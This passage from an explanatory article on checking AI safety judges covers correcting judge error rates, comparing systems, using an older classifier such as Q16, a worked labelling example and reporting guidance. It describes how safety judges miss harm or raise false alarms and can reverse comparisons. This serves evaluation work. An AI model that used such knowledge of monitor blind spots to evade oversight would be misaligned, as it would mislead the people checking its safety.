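Reusing labels is especially risky in comparisons. In the biology test mentioned earlier, Fiedler had Mistral Large judge whether answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B were correct. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate.

| Method | Estimated difference, Gemma minus Qwen | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw rates | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
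| Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The judge's raw rates put the models in the wrong order, and correcting both models with the same error rates made the mistake worse. With shared S and T, the correction divides the raw difference by Youden's J, which can enlarge the difference but can't reverse its sign as long as J is positive. Correcting the order required separate error rates, but Rogan-Gladen with separate rates was too imprecise here to be useful. PPI++ got the order right but exaggerated the gap.

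Fiedler recommends calculating J for each system, and the difference between them, before trusting a corrected comparison. In the biology test, the difference in J was 0.29, and its interval clearly excluded zero. In a similar mathematics test, the interval included zero, yet the shared correction still gave a confident estimate of −8.9 points when the true difference was +0.3. Fiedler therefore uses these figures to warn of problems, not to show that a comparison is sound.

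Even when a judge has the same J on two systems, it can also seriously distort a comparison between them. Suppose it has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity on one system, and 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity on the other, so J is 0.7 for both. If 10% of each system's outputs are harmful, the judge flags 17% of the first system's outputs and 27% of the second's. Teams should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately.

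Safety judges can make more errors in one condition than in another. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) studied whether giving AI agents a memory makes them less safe, and a person checked the judge on 855 pairs of answers. Without memory, the judge made 35 false alarms and missed 4 unsafe answers. With memory, it made 112 false alarms and missed 2. On these pairs, the judge's errors added 9.2 percentage points to the apparent effect of memory.

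Comparing two systems takes twice as many labels when each system needs its own set. Fiedler suggests that teams may share labels in later tests once they have shown that the judge's error rates are stable across the systems involved. A new system that answers in a different style would still need a fresh check.

### What the older classifier is still good for

An older classifier can connect new results to old ones. If earlier papers reported Q16's flag rates, a team can publish Q16's rate on its new images beside the judge's corrected rate. If the team uses the same prompts, version and threshold as the earlier papers, readers can see whether a change comes from the systems being tested or from the switch of evaluator. Q16 doesn't have to be very accurate for this purpose, and the team shouldn't present the comparison as evidence of the judge's accuracy.

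The older classifier can also help choose which images people label. Images that only the classifier flagged are a natural place to look for harm the judge missed. Labeling them can't reveal harm that both the classifier and the judge missed, so the random sample from the fourth cell is still necessary.

Adding the classifier's flags to the judge's may not catch much more harm. In the bowel cancer data from Fanshawe and colleagues, counting a patient as positive if either test was positive left sensitivity at 90% and lowered specificity from 90.1% to 86.4%. Q16 would probably differ more from a judge than a repeated stool test does from the first, but a team should measure the gain before relying on it.

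Finally, a team can use a classifier that never changes to help detect changes in the judge. Suppose the judge's flag rate rises from 12% to 18% after its owner updates the model, while the classifier's stays at 8%. Either the update changed what the judge flags, or the new outputs contain more harm of a kind that the classifier doesn't detect. The team can tell which by running the updated judge on stored outputs that people have already labelled. Fiedler notes that practical guides already recommend this, and it needs no new labels. Comparing flag rates only shows that this check is needed, and it works only if the team keeps its own copy of the classifier, because a hosted service such as Perspective can change too.

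### A complete example

A team wants to report how often a new image generator breaks a written safety policy on a fixed set of prompts. The team generates 10,000 images and runs the judge and an older classifier on all of them. The two agree on 90%. Three people then label 1,000 of the images without seeing either verdict, and the majority decides each image's label.

| Flagged by | Images | Labelled by people | Harmful among those labelled | Estimated harmful in the cell |
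|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 500 | 100 | 90 | 450 |
| Judge only | 700 | 200 | 84 | 294 |
| Classifier only | 300 | 100 | 30 | 90 |
| Neither | 8,500 | 600 | 7 | 99 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,000 | 211 | 933 |

The last column gives the main results. For instance, the judge caught an estimated 450 + 294 = 744 of the 933 harmful images.

| | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Share of images that are harmful | 9.3% | 8.3% to 10.4% |
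| Judge's sensitivity | 80% | 72% to 86% |
| Judge's specificity | 95.0% | 94.3% to 95.5% |
| Judge's precision | 62% | 57% to 67% |
| Classifier's sensitivity | 58% | 52% to 63% |

The judge's raw flag rate was 12%, which overstated the share of harmful images by almost three percentage points. The judge also missed about 189 harmful images, and the classifier missed about 99 of those too.

Collecting 3,000 individual labels takes 25 hours and costs about $690, at half a minute per image and the $27.50 hourly wage used earlier to estimate labelling costs. Having three people label all 10,000 images would cost about $6,900. If the items were chatbot answers that took two minutes each to read, the 3,000 labels would cost $2,750.

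With a simple random sample, the team would have needed human labels for about 3,000 images to estimate the share of harmful images as precisely. Sampling by the judge's verdict alone, in similar proportions, would have reduced that to about 1,400. Most of the reduction therefore comes from the judge, and the classifier removed the need to label roughly 400 more.

Most of the uncertainty about sensitivity comes from the seven harmful images that neither instrument flagged. Labelling another 600 images that neither flagged would cost about $410 and, if the share of harmful images stayed the same, would narrow the interval for sensitivity to about 74–84%.

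The weights are essential. The judge wrongly flagged 126 of the 789 harmless images in the labelled set, an apparent specificity of 84% before weighting. Putting that figure into the Rogan-Gladen formula would give a negative rate of harm.

If the team had instead used its 1,000 labels on the 1,000 disagreements and counted every agreement as correct, it would have estimated the judge's sensitivity at 794 / 884 = 90%. The extra ten points would have come mainly from counting the 99 shared misses as correct.

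Suppose the team wants to compare this generator with a second one, and the judge flags 9% of the second one's images. Using the judge's error rates on the first generator's images, the corrected rate is 5.3%, which looks like a large improvement. But if the judge's specificity on the second generator's images is 98%, the corrected rate is 9.0%, almost the same as the first generator's. The team needs labels for the second generator's images to tell whether there is a real improvement. With another 1,000 labels, the margin of error for the difference would be about 1.5 percentage points.

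### What to report

A paper that relies on a safety judge should give readers:

- the claim that the check supports, and how the team chose the items
- the judge's model version and full prompt, and the classifier's version and threshold
- the counts in all four cells, with the number that people labelled and considered harmful in each
- who the labellers were, what they could see and how often they agreed before any discussion
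- the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each system compared, with confidence intervals
- the raw and corrected flag rates side by side, with the correction method and whether systems shared labels
- the number of unclear or missing verdicts, and the results when these count as flags and when they don't
- any second look at disagreements, kept separate from the main results
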